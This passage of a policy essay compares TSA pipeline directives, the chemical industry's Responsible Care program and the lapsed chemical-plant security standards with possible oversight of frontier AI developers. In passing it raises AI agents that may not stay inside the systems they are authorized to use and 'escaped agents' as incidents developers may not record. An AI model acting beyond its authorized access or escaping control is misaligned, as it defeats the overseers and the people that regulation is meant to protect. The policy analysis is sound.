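TSA's pipeline directives are a good model for AI because they apply to few firms. They cover about 100 of more than 2,200 operators, and those 100 carry 85% of the hazardous liquids and natural gas that pipelines transport. TSA could therefore work through each plan with the operator that wrote it, and a regulator of frontier AI would have far fewer companies to deal with. Requiring government approval would also fill a gap in the state AI laws, which let a developer's framework take effect even if no official thinks it adequate.

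Pipelines change slowly, however. TSA took a year to replace a badly designed directive, and an AI developer may release several new models in that time. Inspectors can also check most of what the directives require, such as whether two networks are connected, and they could check who can copy a model's weights in much the same way. They have no equally dependable way to check whether an AI agent will stay inside the systems it is authorized to use.

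The pipeline case is also relevant to the secrecy of the White House's review framework. TSA now publishes the rules that operators must follow and keeps each company's defenses confidential, so officials can disclose the rules without disclosing the defenses, even when the subject is cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

### Responsible Care and the companies that joined it

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed it favorably, down from 30% ten years earlier. Nash compared environmental codes across American trade associations and found that the codes emerged only in industries the public considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

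The Chemical Manufacturers Association created its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The program had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. It specified what companies had to set up, without setting targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but didn't say how large the reduction should be. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company graded its own progress once a year, no outsider had to verify the grade, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

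The best-known test of the program is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), which covered 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. After the program began, between 130 and 160 of those firms were members at any one time, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which federal law requires factories to report their emissions of listed chemicals. Some chemicals do far more harm per pound than others, so King and Lenox weighted each by its toxicity, dividing the pounds released by the amount that triggers emergency reporting after a spill. That amount is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so ten pounds of arsenic counted as 10 and 10,000 pounds of the alcohol counted as 2.

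Large factories also pollute more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make. The researchers therefore estimated the expected emissions of a facility of a given size in each narrow branch of the industry for each year. A facility's score was the difference between its actual and expected emissions. They averaged the scores of each firm's facilities, giving more weight to the larger ones, and measured how that average changed from year to year.

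Firms were more likely to be members if they polluted more than their peers, were large, had well-known names, or made mostly chemicals. After joining, members did not clean up faster than other firms, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly.

A stricter analysis compared each firm only with itself over time, to remove any lasting difference between members and other firms, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that method relies on firms that joined or left during the study, and few did. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to claim that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, and are more confident that it did not speed it up.

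Their method could have missed some benefits. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, and improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. One explanation they offer is that the program drew public attention to companies that had not joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which made them look dirtier than they were.

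The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) again found no reduction in pollution at members' plants, but they did find fewer accidents. The difference makes sense, because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and may kill its workers, while the neighbors breathe most of the pollution. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, emphasizes that one firm's failure often harms the whole industry.

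Responsible Care later became stricter. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that the industry had added a mandatory security program with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). King has since written that a federal report credited the study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care (*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Tuck School of Business). He writes that programs that work tend to have impartial compliance checks and some outside threat, such as government regulation.

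After reviewing earlier research, King and Lenox suggest that the nuclear power industry's own safety institute succeeded because a government regulator backed it. The institute twice showed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry.

Like nuclear operators, AI developers are few, but they compete more with one another. The White House accord lets each company set its own targets, which was the main weakness of the early Responsible Care program, but it does require an outside auditor. The finding about which companies joined Responsible Care is less relevant to AI, because nearly all the leading American developers have signed some set of promises, so a signature reveals little about which are careless.

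If self-regulation works best where a company suffers from its own failures, it should protect model weights better than it prevents misuse. A developer whose weights are stolen loses its most valuable product, but when a criminal uses its model to attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients.

Nobody could yet repeat this study for AI. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members only because the law required both to publish their emissions in the same units. Researchers who scored the 2023 White House commitments had to rely on what companies chose to disclose, and no public record shows how many attempted thefts of model weights or escaped agents each developer has had. Such a record would be hard to build because, while a factory can measure its emissions, a developer may not notice a theft, and developers may define incidents differently.

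### The chemical-plant standards that expired

Some chemical plants hold materials that terrorists could steal or blow up. In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to regulate the most dangerous plants, and the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards took effect the next year. A site with more than a set quantity of any of about 300 chemicals had to report it. If officials judged the site high-risk, its owner had to assess its weaknesses and submit a security plan for approval. Inspectors then checked that the promised measures were in place.

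In 2012 the department still had not approved a single plan under the program, according to C&EN's *Plant Security Gains Ground*. New managers then approved more than 800 in 18 months. Until late 2014 the program also depended on annual spending bills, and a department official warned that the uncertainty could encourage some companies to ignore their duties. GAO (2020) found that the department had not updated its guidance to plants on meeting the standards, including those on cybersecurity, in more than ten years.

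By 2023, officials had screened more than 40,000 facilities and were regulating about 3,200. The House voted 409 to 1 to renew the program, according to CISA's *Can We Afford the Risk*. But Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the bill in the Senate, and the program's authority expired that July. He objected that the rules duplicated other agencies' work and favored big companies that could afford compliance officers, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*. He also argued that companies had protected their plants before the program existed because they had to insure them (ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024)).

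The insurance argument has some force, since an owner doesn't want to lose an expensive plant, but the neighbors could suffer far greater losses. About 89 million people live or work within two miles of a facility that uses high-risk chemicals, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026).

Murray (2023), in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, described what stopped. She led the program at CISA, which is part of the department.

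- **Inspections.** CISA had been making about 160 a month, and more than a third found security gaps. At that pace it would have made about 6,400 more by November 2026.
- **Vetting.** CISA had been checking about 9,000 names a month against the government's terrorist watchlist, for people who had or wanted access to dangerous chemicals.
- **Tracking.** Plants no longer had to report what they held. Murray estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired dangerous chemicals within four months.

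Murray's figures do not support her claim that CISA would "likely" have identified a known or suspected terrorist during those four months. The vetting program had found just over ten people with possible ties to terrorism since it began. Even if finding them took only five years, the program would have found fewer than one every four months on average. The inspection figures are better evidence, because they show that plants with approved plans still had gaps that outside inspectors could find.

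Owners could now drop any measure that no other law required. Before the lapse, the standards had improved security at covered sites by nearly 60% on average, according to an early 2024 article in HSToday. That figure describes defenses such as fences, alarms and training, not a reduction in attacks, which are too rare to measure. How much of the improvement remains is unknown because inspections ended with the program.

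CISA kept offering voluntary help through a program called ChemLock, which Murray called "in no way a replacement", but that help later shrank too. A budget document quoted by Chemical Facility Security News (2026) provided for eliminating ChemLock, and GAO found that CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. CISA cut most on-site assessments but still offered training and cybersecurity guidance. The binding program remained lapsed in November 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

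Because the statute had an expiration date, its opponents only had to prevent a vote to end it. The same could happen to an AI law that Congress passes for a few years at a time. Expiration dates are useful in a field that changes quickly because they force legislators to reconsider outdated rules. Congress could keep that advantage by setting a review date and leaving the duties in force until it votes to change them.

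Inspecting a handful of AI developers would take far fewer people than inspecting 3,200 chemical sites, but it would be harder to know what to inspect. An official can weigh the chlorine in a tank and compare the result with a list, and the danger of a given amount of chlorine doesn't change from year to year. Computing power is a much less stable measure of a model's danger. Going ten years without an update was a weakness in the guidance for chemical plants, and AI guidance would become useless well within that time if it weren't updated.

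The loss of vetting is the closest parallel to AI. After July 2023, companies could keep their fences and guards, but they could not search the terrorist watchlist themselves, and the companies and officials GAO interviewed called this their most significant challenge. A developer that fears an employee might copy its weights for a foreign government has a similar problem, since it can check references and log access but cannot search intelligence files. In September 2026, GAO recommended that the government offer voluntary vetting to chemical plants, but the Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation.
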